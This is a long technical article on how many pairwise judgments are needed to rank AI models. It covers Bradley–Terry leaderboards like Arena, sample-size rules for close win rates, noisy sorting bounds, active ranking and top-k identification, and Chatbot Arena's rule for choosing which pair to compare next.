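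Each of these intervals has a 95% chance of containing the true score, but a ranking depends on all of them at once. For their formal guarantee, Chiang and colleagues use wider intervals that have a 95% chance of all containing the true scores together, so that with this probability no model gets a worse rank than its true one. For the three items, this makes each interval about a quarter wider, so A's and C's overlap and all three items tie for first.

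Checking whether intervals overlap is a cautious test even without that correction. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source Python package behind the leaderboard, fits the Bradley–Terry model with reweighting and closed-form intervals, and runs more than 30 times as fast as the code it replaced. In its sample output, from votes released in July 2025, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1098 points, with an interval from 1082 to 1114, and OpenAI's o3 scores 1079, with an interval from 1073 to 1086. The intervals overlap, so this test would not rank o3 below the preview. But the gap is 18.5 points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 36 if the two models' errors are independent. For someone comparing only these two models, that is some evidence that the preview was better.

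## How many judgments it takes to separate two close competitors

The Gemini preview's lead of 18.5 Elo points over o3 means winning about 52.7% of direct comparisons. Distinguishing that from an even split takes thousands of judgments. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin over 50%, so halving the margin quadruples it.

### Where the rule comes from

Suppose n independent judges compare A with B, and each prefers A with probability ½ + δ. A's share of the wins has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n. If the two were equal, the share would fall within 1.96 standard deviations of one half 95% of the time. The difference is therefore statistically significant at the 5% level when the share is more than 0.98/√n from one half.

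When A really is better, its share centres on ½ + δ and falls more than 1.28 standard deviations below that only 10% of the time. So a test with 90% *power*, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a difference that exists, needs

δ ≥ (1.96 + 1.28) × 0.5/√n,

which rearranges to n ≈ 2.63/δ². Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, recommends this formula for planning evaluations. In Lee's example a model wins 56% of its comparisons, so δ = 0.06 and the formula gives 731 judgments.

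The constant depends on how much certainty the team wants. Accepting 80% power lowers it to 1.96, and testing at the 1% level raises it to 3.72. A team that has to pick one of the two models anyway may not need a significance test. If it takes whichever model wins more votes, 0.41/δ² judgments give it a 90% chance of picking the better one, which is less than a sixth of the number needed for the original test.

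The number of judgments needed still grows at least in proportion to 1/δ² as δ shrinks, whichever test is used. Lee proves that for any test, the chance of a false alarm plus the chance of a miss is at least ½e^(−K), where K (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the judgments as a whole depart from coin flips. Each judgment adds only about 2δ² to K, so keeping the two error rates to 5% and 10% takes at least 0.6/δ² judgments.

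### The rule in Elo points

Between close competitors, each Elo point of difference adds about 0.00144 to the stronger model's probability of winning a comparison. The number of direct votes needed for 90% power is therefore roughly 1.27 million divided by the square of the gap in Elo points.

| Gap in Elo points | Win rate of the better model | Votes for 90% power | Votes to pick the better one 90% of the time |
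|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 76.0% | 39 | 6 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 134 | 21 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 514 | 80 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 3,180 | 500 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 12,700 | 1,980 |
| 2 | 50.3% | 317,000 | 49,600 |

The gaps between the leading models on Arena's text leaderboard fall near the bottom of this table. On 30 November 2026, IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese news site's weekly summary of Arena's rankings, listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1520. Confirming a seven-point gap would take about 25,900 direct votes. The models in sixth to tenth place were within three points of each other. IT之家's 7 September summary showed the top two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6, two points apart. By the end of November, each had thousands more votes and they were one point apart, a gap that would take 1.27 million direct votes to confirm.

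Arena can also use votes against third models, so not all those votes have to be direct comparisons between the pair. If A and B have each been compared with many opponents of similar strength whose own scores are precise, subtracting B's score from A's estimates the gap. Both scores contain errors, so each model needs about twice as many votes in total as the pair would need head to head. A seven-point gap therefore requires about 52,000 votes per model, but Carbon had 4,255 and Argon had 28,856.

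Measuring one gap this way takes four times as many votes as a direct contest, but the same votes also help place every other model. If 20 equally strong models all play each other equally often, each pair needs only a tenth of the direct votes in the table. These reductions depend on the Bradley–Terry model fitting well.

### How common close contests are

Lee looked for close contests in four sets of human preferences. Two involve chat: votes from Chatbot Arena, where users write their own prompts, and human judgments on MT-Bench's fixed set of prompts. Pick-a-Pic contains choices between generated images. On BigCodeArena, people can run both models' code before choosing between them.

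| Data | Comparisons in the analysis | Margin of 0.10 or less | Median margin among those | Judgments for 90% power at that margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34 model pairs, at least 200 judgments each | 6 (17.6%) | 0.072 | 506 |
| MT-Bench | 15 model pairs | 3 (20%) | 0.037 | 1,878 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 5,016 model pairs on single prompts, at least 10 judgments each | 710 (14.2%) | 0.045 | over 1,000 |
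| BigCodeArena | 66 model pairs, at least 10 judgments each | 27 (41%) | 0.049 | over 1,000 |

Most of the Arena contests were easy. The median margin was 0.321, which takes 26 judgments to detect. Only six of the 34 pairs were hard, so the true share of hard cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 34%. Some of the image and code comparisons rest on as few as ten judgments, which can make a clear preference look like a near-tie. If people prefer one image to another 70% of the time, ten judgments will still split 6–4, 5–5 or 4–6 about a third of the time.

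Among today's leading models, the share of near-ties is probably far higher than 17.6%. Lee's threshold for a near-tie, a margin of 0.10, corresponds to about 70 Elo points, and the median pair in Lee's Arena data was about 265 points apart. In IT之家's November table, only 26 points separated first place from tenth, a margin of 0.037, so all 45 pairs in the top ten are near-ties by Lee's threshold.

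Lee also argues that curated prompts, like those in MT-Bench, make differences easier to detect, but the evidence is weak. MT-Bench's median margin was 0.285, no larger than Arena's 0.321. Lee relies mainly on the finding that win rates varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Arena. But nearly every Arena prompt appeared only once for a given pair of models, so its win rate could only be 0 or 1, and the calculation counts all disagreement among judges as variation between prompts. MT-Bench has several judgments per question, so the analysis can separate the two. MT-Bench did better when Lee drew equally large samples from both datasets, but the sample counts suggest that this comparison covered about 146 Arena pairs instead of the original 34.

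All of Lee's main figures leave out ties, so they understate how many judgments a buyer has to pay for. The median tie rate was 11.4% across the well-sampled Arena pairs and 21.1% among the near-ties. At the higher rate, a buyer has to collect about 930 judgments to get 731 decisive ones. Counting each tie as half a win doesn't lower this total, because it shrinks the margin by the same factor as the variance of the votes.

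### When a hundred examples are enough

Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) were more optimistic in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, concluding that 50 articles are enough to establish which of two summarization models people prefer. Professional proofreaders, paid $325 each, ranked summaries by GPT-4, FlanT5 and StableLM for 100 articles from each of three news collections. In seven of the nine comparisons (three pairs of models on three collections), the winner was preferred on between 68% and 90% of the articles. The study needed few examples because these gaps were large; for such win rates, the 2.63/δ² rule gives between 16 and 81 judgments.

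The other two contests had win rates of 54% and 58%, which call for about 1,640 and 410 judgments. Shaib and colleagues tested whether their results were stable by drawing samples of 25 and 50 from the same 100 articles, but this shows only whether small samples match the full set, not whether the full set is right. With one judgment per article, a 54% win rate on 100 articles has a 95% interval from 44% to 64%. (A 54% result should also have reversed in plenty of the 1,000 samples of 50, yet the study reports no reversals, so something in its figures for this pair is off.)

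The margin also depended on what the proofreaders had to judge. In one collection, StableLM beat GPT-4 on about a fifth of the articles when proofreaders chose the better summary overall, but on well over half when they chose the one that best captured the main details. The first margin would be no use for estimating how many judgments the second question needs.

### Moving judgments between prompts

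Lee works out when a buyer who can't afford more judgments gains by concentrating them on the prompts that best separate the two models. If the prompts are sorted into types, such as coding and translation, and δᵢ is the margin on type i, then each judgment on that type adds about 2δᵢ² to K. When the margin is the same on every type, moving judgments between types doesn't change K.

If the margins differ by prompt type but the buyer doesn't know how, shifting judgments toward one type is risky. Suppose coding and translation each make up half the prompts, and the buyer uses 800 of 1,000 judgments on coding. If the models differ only at translation, 200 judgments help detect the difference, compared with 500 under an even split. Lee's theorem covers any number of types. The worst case for any plan is that the whole difference lies in the type with the fewest judgments relative to its share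 of the prompts. Allocating judgments in proportion to those shares avoids underweighting any type, and no other plan can improve on its worst case by more than a constant factor.

Screening can help when most of the difference comes from a few types. Lee's two-stage method collects a few judgments on every type, then uses the remaining judgments on the 10–30% of types with the largest observed margins. Suppose there are ten equally common types, with a margin of 0.20 on one and zero on the rest. The overall margin is 0.02, which takes about 6,600 judgments to detect. Screening each type with 24 judgments takes 240 in total. About four times in five, the type with the 0.20 margin will be among the top three. The margin across those three is then 0.067, and another 590 judgments are enough for 90% power.

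Screening helped much less when Lee tested it on real preferences. When Lee replayed Arena votes with the prompts grouped into broad types, such as by language, screening did not raise average power and sometimes lowered it. On MT-Bench, it raised average power over 15 pairs from 6.7% to 8.1%, and the pair that benefited most gained 17.5 percentage points. Neither average is of much practical use, because a test at the 5% level would report a difference 5% of the time even if there were none.

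Screening also changes the question to whether the models differ at all on *any* type of prompt, which is what Lee's theorems cover. If A is better at code and B is better at poetry by the same amount, a tester can detect a difference even though neither model is better overall. To learn which model users would prefer on their usual mix of prompts, the tester still has to sample that mix or reweight the results to match it.

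### More prompts or more raters per prompt

A budget of B judgments can buy one judge on each of B prompts, or K judges on each of B/K prompts. If σ_b² is the variance in win rates between prompts and σ_w² is the variance between judges on the same prompt, the average win rate has variance

(Kσ_b² + σ_w²)/B.

The total number of judgments needed is smallest when each prompt is judged once (K = 1). If prompts account for a fifth of the total variance, using three judges per prompt takes 40% more judgments than using one to reach the same precision. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that in machine translation, rating n documents once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

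The formula leaves out the cost of new prompts. If a new prompt costs as much as c judgments, the best number of judges per prompt is √(cσ_w²/σ_b²). If prompts account for a fifth of the variance and c = 4, the best number is four. Extra judges therefore make more sense in a study like GDPval, where each task is a substantial piece of professional work, than on a platform where users keep supplying new prompts.

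Taking a majority vote among the extra judges discards some of the information in their votes. Suppose each judge prefers A with probability 56% on every prompt. A majority of three then prefers A 59% of the time, so detecting the difference takes about 327 prompts and 982 judgments, compared with 731 judgments when every vote counts separately. A majority vote is more useful for estimating the share of prompts on which most people prefer A.

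Some research supports using more raters per item, but for a different kind of evaluation. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated comparisons between models that predict human ratings, such as how toxic a comment is. When they scored models by their average distance from the human ratings, extra raters helped more than extra items, because the measure depends on knowing each item's average rating accurately. Even with 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 raters per item to reach significance. When they instead counted the items on which one model came closer than the other, extra items helped more. That count is more like a preference vote, but the evidence on how many raters it needs is mixed. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues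 (2026) got their best results for this count with 100 raters per item on two datasets and only four on a third.

Pandita and colleagues also studied the effect of having the same people rate many items, which earlier calculations had ignored. In a toxicity dataset where the same raters judged every comment in a batch of 20, accounting for this effect raised the minimum number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 on four of their eight measures.

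Influences shared across judgments raise the number needed most when the competitors are close. For a margin of 0.05, Lee's rule requires 1,051 independent judgments. If every pair of judgments has a correlation of 0.0001, the requirement rises to 1,174. At a correlation of 0.001, no number is enough, because the shared part of the error never averages out. Lee found almost no correlation within prompts on Arena, but nearly every prompt appeared only once, so there were few judgments of the same prompt to compare. The check also did not cover people who voted repeatedly.

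### Reading an inconclusive result

When a test finds no significant difference, the two models may be equally good or the test may have been too small. Lee recommends reporting the smallest margin the study could reliably have detected, which at 90% power is about 1.62/√n for n judgments. That is 0.16 (about 117 Elo points) with 100 judgments and 0.072 (about 51 points) with 500. A null result from 500 judgments is therefore very little evidence against a 10-point gap.

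If A wins 265 of 500 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from 49% to 57%, which corresponds to a lead of −10 to 52 Elo points. This is inconclusive, but B is unlikely to be far ahead, while A could be substantially ahead. Similarly, Gemini 4 Carbon's seven-point lead over Argon is not statistically significant. But if the errors in the two scores are independent and we have no prior opinion about the models, the odds are about eight to one that Carbon is better.

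Lee also suggests running a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments and putting the observed margin into the formula, but a pilot that small gives an imprecise estimate. If A wins 28 of 50, the estimated margin is 0.06, but the 95% interval for the win rate runs from 42% to 70%. If the true rate is 70%, 67 judgments would be enough. If it is 50%, which is also in the interval, there is no difference to detect. It is safer to decide in advance the smallest margin that matters and budget for enough judgments to detect it.

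Small studies can also overstate the differences they find. With 100 judgments, a result is significant only if one side wins at least 60. If A's true win rate is 56%, this happens about one time in four, and A's estimated margin over 50% is then at least 10 percentage points instead of the true 6.

To show that two models are practically equal, a tester must choose a margin too small to matter and collect enough judgments to rule out a larger difference in either direction. For a margin of 0.02, or about 14 Elo points, a standard equivalence test with 90% power takes about 6,800 judgments, even if the models are exactly equal. Detecting a real margin of 0.02 takes about 6,600.

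## How many comparisons it takes to sort a list when answers are noisy

If we assume for now that the judge is never wrong, merge sort can rank the sixteen candidate answers from the first section with at most 49 comparisons, and about 46 on average, out of 120 possible pairs. It sorts the answers into eight ordered pairs, then merges the pairs into ordered fours, the fours into eights, and the eights into the full list. To merge two ordered lists, it compares the best remaining item of each, moves the winner to the output, and repeats. It can skip the other pairs because earlier results imply their order. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, then A ranks above C.

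It is hard to do much better than merge sort. Sixteen answers can be ordered in 16! ways, about 21 trillion, and each comparison at best halves the number of orders still possible. Since log₂(16!) is 44.3, finding the order takes 44.3 bits of information, and no method can guarantee finding it in fewer than 45 comparisons. For long lists, log₂(n!) is close to n log₂ n, and so is the number of comparisons merge sort needs.

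A judge who is wrong a quarter of the time gives less than one bit per answer. Information theory puts the amount at

I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 when p = 0, 0 when p = ½ and about 0.19 when p = ¼. Learning 44.3 bits at that rate takes some 235 answers, however cleverly one chooses the questions. Wang, Ghaddar and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Sorting Capacity*, turn this argument into a formal bound. Someone who accepts a 5% chance of a wrong order still needs about 221.

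### Repeating each question until it is reliable

The obvious method is to run merge sort, ask each question several times and take the majority answer. Merge sort never rechecks a result, so every comparison has to be correct. For a 95% chance that all 49 are, each majority can be wrong only about one time in a thousand. With p = ¼, that takes 33 answers per comparison, or up to 1,617 in all, nearly seven times the floor.

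(A general formula for the number of repeats, which *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (2026) uses, is the smallest odd number above ln(N/ε)/(2δ²), for N comparisons and an overall failure chance of ε. It gives 57 here, because it is a safe bound and not an exact count.)

Some of the waste comes from fixing the number of repeats in advance. If the first seven answers all favour A, the other 26 will almost never change the result. Gu and Xu (2023) describe the standard remedy in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, which is to keep asking until one item has a large enough lead. When p = ¼, each answer triples the odds in favour of the item it supports, so a lead of seven answers gives odds of 3⁷, or 2,187 to one. Reaching that lead takes 14 answers on average. Merge sort then uses about 640 answers on average and gets the whole order right 98% of the time.

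The rest of the waste comes from merge sort itself. Fourteen answers can carry up to 2.6 bits, but merge sort uses them only to decide which of two items is better, which is at most one bit. A more efficient method would accept less certainty early on and let later answers correct mistakes.

The problem gets worse as lists get longer, because more comparisons mean more chances of a mistake. With 33 answers per comparison, merge sort on 1,000 items would still make about eight errors. Wang and colleagues show that no fixed number of repeats is enough for arbitrarily long lists. The number has to grow in proportion to log n, which brings the total number of answers to the order of n log² n.

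### The Gu–Xu bound

Uriel Feige and colleagues showed in 1994 that the extra logarithm is unnecessary, but the exact multiple of n log n remained open. When p = 0.1, the best known lower bound was 1.88 n log₂ n and the best known method took 6.21 n log₂ n. Gu and Xu closed the gap. To sort n items with a failure chance that goes to zero as the list grows, it is both necessary and sufficient to ask about

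[ 1/I(p) + 1/((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p)) ] × n log₂ n

questions.

The part with 1/I(p) is the number of comparisons needed to learn the order, which takes roughly n log₂ n bits at I(p) bits per answer. The other part is the number needed to confirm it. Each vote on a pair moves the logarithm of the odds up or down by log₂((1 − p)/p). Right votes outnumber wrong ones by a fraction 1 − 2p of all votes, so the average gain per vote is (1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p). A list of n items has n − 1 neighbouring pairs, and getting them all right requires odds of about n to one on each, or log₂ n on the logarithmic scale. Even someone who already had the correct order and only wanted to check it would need these confirming comparisons.

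| Error rate | Bits per answer | Learning | Confirming | Total multiple of n log₂ n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.531 | 1.88 | 0.39 | 2.28 |
| 0.25 | 0.189 | 5.30 | 1.26 | 6.56 |
| 0.40 | 0.029 | 34.4 | 8.5 | 43.0 |
| 0.45 | 0.007 | 138 | 35 | 173 |

For small margins the total is close to 0.43/δ², so the inverse-square rule for two competitors carries over to whole lists.

### How the algorithm works

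The main tool is *noisy binary search*, which places a new item in a list that is already in order. Ordinary binary search compares the new item with the middle one, discards half the list and repeats, so one wrong answer permanently sends the item to the wrong half. A noisy search keeps a probability for every possible slot and compares the new item with the one that divides the total probability most evenly. It multiplies the probabilities on the side the judge favoured by 1 − p and those on the other side by p, then rescales them to add up to one. A wrong answer adds a few comparisons but rules nothing out. Placing one item among fifteen others means choosing between 16 slots, which takes 4 bits of information, or about 21 comparisons before any final confirmation.

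Gu and Xu's algorithm sorts a list in four steps:

1. Pick a random subset of about one item in every log₂ n and sort it. In a long list the subset is small enough for this cost to be negligible.
2. Place each remaining item between two members of the subset by noisy binary search, accepting a failure rate of one in log₂ n. This step accounts for the learning cost.
3. Sort the small group of items between each two neighbouring members of the subset, this time very reliably. This step accounts for the confirming cost.
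4. Compare the items at the ends of each group with the subset members on either side. Take out any that do not belong and reinsert them with a more careful search. Only about one item in log₂ n needs this.

The saving comes from requiring high reliability only between items that are already close together. Inserting items one at a time into a growing list takes more comparisons, because each new item has to be confirmed against both the neighbour above it and the neighbour below. This doubles the number of confirming comparisons and raises the multiple at p = ¼ from 6.6 to 7.8.

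### Why no method can beat it

Gu and Xu prove that the number of comparisons needed to learn the order and the number needed to confirm it add up, because the overlap between the two sets of comparisons is negligible. They divide the true order into consecutive groups of log₂ n items, without telling the algorithm where the cuts are. They then make the task easier: the algorithm need not order the items within a group, and whenever it compares two items from the same group, it is told without noise that they share a group. The algorithm must still learn nearly all of the n log₂ n bits, and almost all of them have to come from comparisons between items in different groups.

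In the original problem, if the votes for the true order of two neighbouring items in a group outnumber the votes against it by W, then the list with those two swapped is less likely than the true list by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)^W. There are almost n such swaps. For the true list to be more likely than all the swapped lists combined, W has to reach about log₂ n / log₂((1 − p)/p) on a typical pair, and each question raises W by only 1 − 2p on average. All these questions compare items in the same group, so none of them counts towards the learning cost.

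The formula is asymptotic, so it becomes accurate only as lists get very long. For sixteen items it gives 420 answers, which may be too few or more than necessary. The proof relies on each small group having at most 3(log₂ n)² items, which is 48 when n = 16, three times the whole list. At 1,000 items the limit is still almost 300. The formula is a good guide to how the number of answers needed grows with the error rate and the length of the list, but it is unreliable for estimating that number for a short list.

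### What the sixteen answers cost

For a list this short, it is better to calculate directly how many comparisons particular methods need. The table assumes, as before, that p = ¼ on every pair and that the answers are independent.

| Goal | Method | Answers | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full order | Theoretical floor | 221 | 95% |
| Full order | Merge sort, seven-vote lead | 640 on average | 98% |
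| Full order | Merge sort, 33 answers each | up to 1,617 | 95% |
| Full order | Every pair 25 times, most consistent order | 3,000 | about 95% |
| Full order | Every pair 176 times, counting wins | about 21,000 | about 95% |
| Top four, in order | Shortened merge sort, six-vote lead | 370 on average | 96% |
| Best answer | Knockout, four-vote lead | 117 on average | 95% |

Asking about every pair equally often takes many comparisons because most of the answers don't help to order neighbours, the items next to each other in the true ranking. When the error rate is the same on every pair, two neighbours are equally likely to beat any other item, so only their direct comparisons show which is better. Nobody knows in advance which pairs are neighbours, so all 120 pairs need 25 answers each. Ranking by total wins is far worse, because the totals include results against other items, which only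 add noise when comparing two neighbours. A Bradley–Terry fit would give the same ranking as counting wins here. The model doesn't describe this judge, because no set of scores makes every item beat every lower one exactly 75% of the time.

Long lists show the same contrast. *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting* (Mao, Weed and Rigollet, 2017) shows that after N comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the best possible ranking still has on the order of n³/(Nδ²) pairs in the wrong order. Reducing this to one wrong pair per item takes on the order of n²/δ² comparisons, whereas choosing each comparison based on earlier answers can recover the full order with on the order of n log n.

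Finding only the best answer or the top few takes fewer comparisons than sorting the whole list. The best of sixteen answers wins a knockout tournament if its four matches are judged correctly, and mistakes in the other eleven matches don't change that. The tournament takes 117 judgments, including repeats, which is slightly fewer than judging all 120 pairs once, and judging each pair only once would often pick the wrong winner. To find the top four, merge sort can drop everything below fourth place at each merge, so it needs at most 32 comparisons instead of 49.

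For longer lists, a knockout should spend more votes on the later rounds, where few matches remain. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing*, show that the cost of finding the best item then grows in proportion to n, compared with n log n for sorting. If all the questions have to be fixed in advance, even finding the best item takes on the order of n² answers. (An algorithm by Mohajer and colleagues, one of those that *Active Learners as Efficient PRP Rerankers* (2026) tests on search results, extends the tournament idea to the top k.)

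At $1.75 per comparison, the earlier estimate for annotators paid $15 an hour, sorting the full list costs about $1,120 and finding the best answer costs about $205. At GDPval's first-review rate of $86, sorting the list costs $55,000 and finding the best answer costs $10,100.

### When asking again brings back the same mistake

All these totals depend on repeated answers being independent, but a lawyer who overlooked a flaw in a memo may well overlook it again. In the extreme case, errors are *persistent*, meaning that asking about the same pair again always returns the same answer, right or wrong.

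*Noisy Sorting Without Resampling* (Braverman and Mossel, 2007) studies this case, in which nobody can expect to recover the true order. If the one available answer about two neighbours in the true order is wrong, swapping them gives a list that agrees with one more answer, so the wrong list looks more likely than the right one. With p = ¼, the answers on all fifteen neighbouring pairs are right only 1.3% of the time, so no method can find the full order of the sixteen outputs more often than that, even after asking about all 120 pairs.

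An approximate order is still possible. Braverman and Mossel choose the order that contradicts the fewest answers and prove that, with high probability, its worst-placed item is only on the order of log n places from where it belongs. The average item is off by at most a constant number of places, however long the list. Their method needs on the order of n log n questions, but its running time is impractical. In *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025) calculate from the original analysis that it grows as n to the power of roughly 110,525/(1 − 2p)⁴, an exponent of about 1.8 million when p = ¼. Their own algorithm achieves the same accuracy in time proportional to n log n, provided p is below ¼. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this accuracy by more than a constant factor.

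Human errors seem to fall between independent and persistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response 68% of the time. If their errors had been fully persistent, they would have made the same choice every time, so much of the noise was new on the second attempt, and asking the same person again would have added some information. We can't tell from this figure how often people made the same error twice. Using a different judge for each repeat avoids repeating one person's persistent errors, but not errors that most judges share.

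### When close pairs are harder

The people in that study were less consistent when they had first called one response only "slightly better". *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) similarly reports high inconsistency among qualified human evaluators comparing complex, high-quality responses. This affects how many comparisons a sorting method needs, because it has to resolve the pairs that judges find hardest.

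Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking*, drop the single error rate. They assume only that a true order exists and that the better item of any pair wins more than half the time. The method does not know the margins beforehand. If Δᵢ is the margin between item i and its closest neighbour, finding the full order with a failure chance of ε takes on the order of

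Σᵢ (1/Δᵢ²) × [ log(n/ε) + log log(1/Δᵢ) ]

comparisons. The double logarithm is the price of not knowing the margins. Ren and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no method can do better by more than a constant factor. They also give an algorithm that achieves this when an item's chance of winning never falls as its opponents get worse.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, sorting the sixteen answers takes 16 × 1/0.25² = 256 units when every margin is 0.25. If the eleventh and twelfth answers are instead nearly tied, with a margin of 0.01, those two take 10,000 units each. The total rises to 20,224, and about 99% of it goes to that one pair near the bottom of the list.

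A buyer can avoid this by deciding in advance which mistakes to accept. If any pair with a margin below 0.05 may be reversed, sorting takes at most about 16 × 1/0.05² = 6,400 units, under slightly stronger assumptions about how margins add up along the list. Ren and colleagues suggest running an exact method and a tolerant one side by side and stopping when either finishes, which takes at most twice as many units as the method that needs fewer.

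### Active ranking by average win rate

Sorting methods rely on a true order. Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, do without one. They rank items by their average win rate against all the others, which is the Borda score from the second section and exists even if preferences run in circles. To find the top k, their algorithm works in rounds:

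1. Compare every unsettled item with another item chosen at random, and update its win rate.
2. Calculate a margin of error for the win rates. After t rounds it is roughly proportional to 1/√t.
3. If an item's win rate is clearly above that of the item in place k + 1, accept it into the top k. If it is clearly below that of the item in place k, reject it. In both cases, stop asking about it, though it can still serve as an opponent.
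4. Finish when no unsettled items remain.

For a full ranking, the algorithm treats each position as its own group and fixes an item in place once the item's win rate is clearly different from those of its neighbours on both sides.

As in the margin rule for two competitors, each item needs about one over the square of its gap in comparisons, where the gap is the distance between its average win rate and the boundary it has to be separated from. Heckel and colleagues prove that no method with the same guarantee can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors, as long as win probabilities stay away from 0 and 1.

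The guarantee requires many comparisons in practice. With sixteen items, a 5% failure chance and the margins of error used in the proof, the algorithm needs nearly 200 rounds per item to separate one that always wins from one that always loses. Heckel and colleagues call those constants conservative and use much smaller ones in their simulations. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) compared active ranking with plain win counting on totals of 8 to 256 comparisons and found almost no difference in accuracy. An algorithm that needs so much evidence has little chance of placing any item with so few comparisons. Win counting also allows all the questions to be sent at once.

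### Why assuming a Bradley–Terry curve saves little

Active ranking does not assume the Bradley–Terry model. Heckel and colleagues prove that assuming it reduces the number of comparisons needed by at most a logarithmic factor, again provided win probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. For any possible list of average win rates, there is a Bradley–Terry model with the same averages, and ranking its items is about as hard as in the general case. Intuitively, the model helps by making use of indirect comparisons, but averaging over random opponents does this too, since every match an item plays counts towards its score.

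In simulations with ten items, Heckel and colleagues found that active ranking needed fewer comparisons to find the best item than two methods designed for more structured preferences, except when some win probabilities were close to 1. When they replaced a fraction of the probabilities in a Bradley–Terry model with random numbers, the two other methods began to fail often, while active ranking stayed within its permitted failure rate.

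When answers are almost free of error, sorting can find the best item in about n log n comparisons, while active ranking takes on the order of n² log n.

Despite the theorem, some assumptions can greatly reduce the number of comparisons. In the sixteen-answer example, every answer beats the next one 75% of the time, but their average win rates differ by only 0.033. By the rule for active ranking, the full order takes 16/0.033², or about 14,400 units, against 256 by Ren and colleagues' formula. The formulas' constants differ, but not by enough to explain a factor of 56. In a Bradley–Terry model with the same average win rates, neighbours would beat each other only 53–54% of the time, and the larger number of comparisons would be unavoidable. The number needed therefore depends much more on whether judges stay accurate when two items are close than on the exact shape of the curve. The evidence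 on repeated judgments suggests that they don't, so the figure of 640 judgments for merge sort is optimistic for real judges.

### Paying only for the top

When close pairs are hard to order, finding only the top of the list can save even more comparisons. Suppose the average win rates of sixteen answers run from 0.875 down to 0.125 in steps of 0.05. An answer one step from the nearest answer it must be separated from needs 1/0.05² = 400 units of comparisons, an answer two steps away needs 100, and one three steps away needs 44. A full order takes 6,400 units because every answer has a neighbour one step away. Finding the best answer takes 1,032 and finding the top four takes 1,195, because most answers are far enough from the cutoff to need few comparisons. Choosing pairs at random would take on the order of 6,400 units, times a logarithmic factor, even for the top four. In longer lists,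 where the gaps shrink in proportion to 1/n, Heckel and colleagues put the number of comparisons at about n² for active ranking and n³ for random pairs.

Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons*, give the best possible plan when the Bradley–Terry model does hold. A wrong top k must reverse at least one *boundary pair*, made up of an item that belongs in the top k and one that doesn't. For the top four of sixteen there are 48 such pairs. Their algorithm refits the scores after each answer and gradually shifts towards the comparisons that best rule out the reversals still plausible. It stops once the answers have made every reversal sufficiently unlikely. As the permitted chance of failure goes to zero, the expected number of comparisons matches the theoretical minimum, including constants, but this result gives little indication of how many comparisons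 95% confidence requires.

A simpler rule can also work when only a few comparisons are possible. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) estimates each item's chance of belonging to the top k and compares items more often when that chance is near one half. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, as the judge, this rule put about three times as many comparisons on items at the top-k boundary as an even spread would have. It found most of the true top k with fewer comparisons than the alternatives, including a rule that tried to reduce uncertainty about the whole ranking.

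The saving disappears if the answers on either side of the cutoff are nearly tied. If the fourth and fifth answers differ by only 0.01 in average win rate, finding the top four requires 10,000 units for each of those two answers. Finding the top three or the top five would take far fewer comparisons.

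## Choosing which pair to ask about next

After the first few answers, a tester has a rough idea of the ranking and can use it to choose the next pair. The algorithms in the previous section do this to guarantee a correct order with a stated chance of failure. People who run leaderboards usually want scores as well, have no fixed end date, and use simpler rules. Most of these rules favour pairs with few votes, pairs whose winner is hard to predict, or a mix of the two.

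### Shrinking the widest intervals

By January 2024 Chatbot Arena had more than 50 models, and so at least 1,225 pairs. Chiang and colleagues at LMSYS estimated a win rate for every pair and drew the next pair at random, with probability

P(a) ∝ √(Σ̂ₐ / nₐ) − √(Σ̂ₐ / (nₐ + 1)).

Here nₐ is the number of votes on pair a so far and Σ̂ₐ is the estimated variance for that pair. √(Σ̂ₐ / nₐ) is the current standard error of the win rate, and the other square root is the standard error it would have after one more vote. The chance of showing a pair is therefore proportional to how much its confidence interval would shrink.

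The number of past votes matters much more in this formula than how close the contest is. If two pairs have the same variance, one with 25 votes is about eight times as likely to be chosen as one with 100. If they have the same number of votes, and Σ̂ₐ is the variance of a single vote, a pair that splits 50–50 is only 1.7 times as likely to be chosen as one that splits 90–10.

Chiang and colleagues tested the rule by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to 213,576 past votes and simulating new votes from those scores. Estimating the table of win rates to a precision of 0.2 took 4,400 votes with the rule, 35% fewer than the 6,800 needed with random pairs. The rule reduced the votes needed to estimate the scores to a precision of 0.3 by only 5%, from 17,200 to 16,400.

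The difference probably arises because 6,800 votes over 1,225 pairs is only five or six per pair. Random choice would leave about one pair in twelve with two votes or fewer, making those win rates very imprecise. Scores are less affected because they also draw on votes against shared opponents. The leaderboard ranks models by score, so the 5% is more relevant. It amounts to 800 votes, less than a day's worth at the time.

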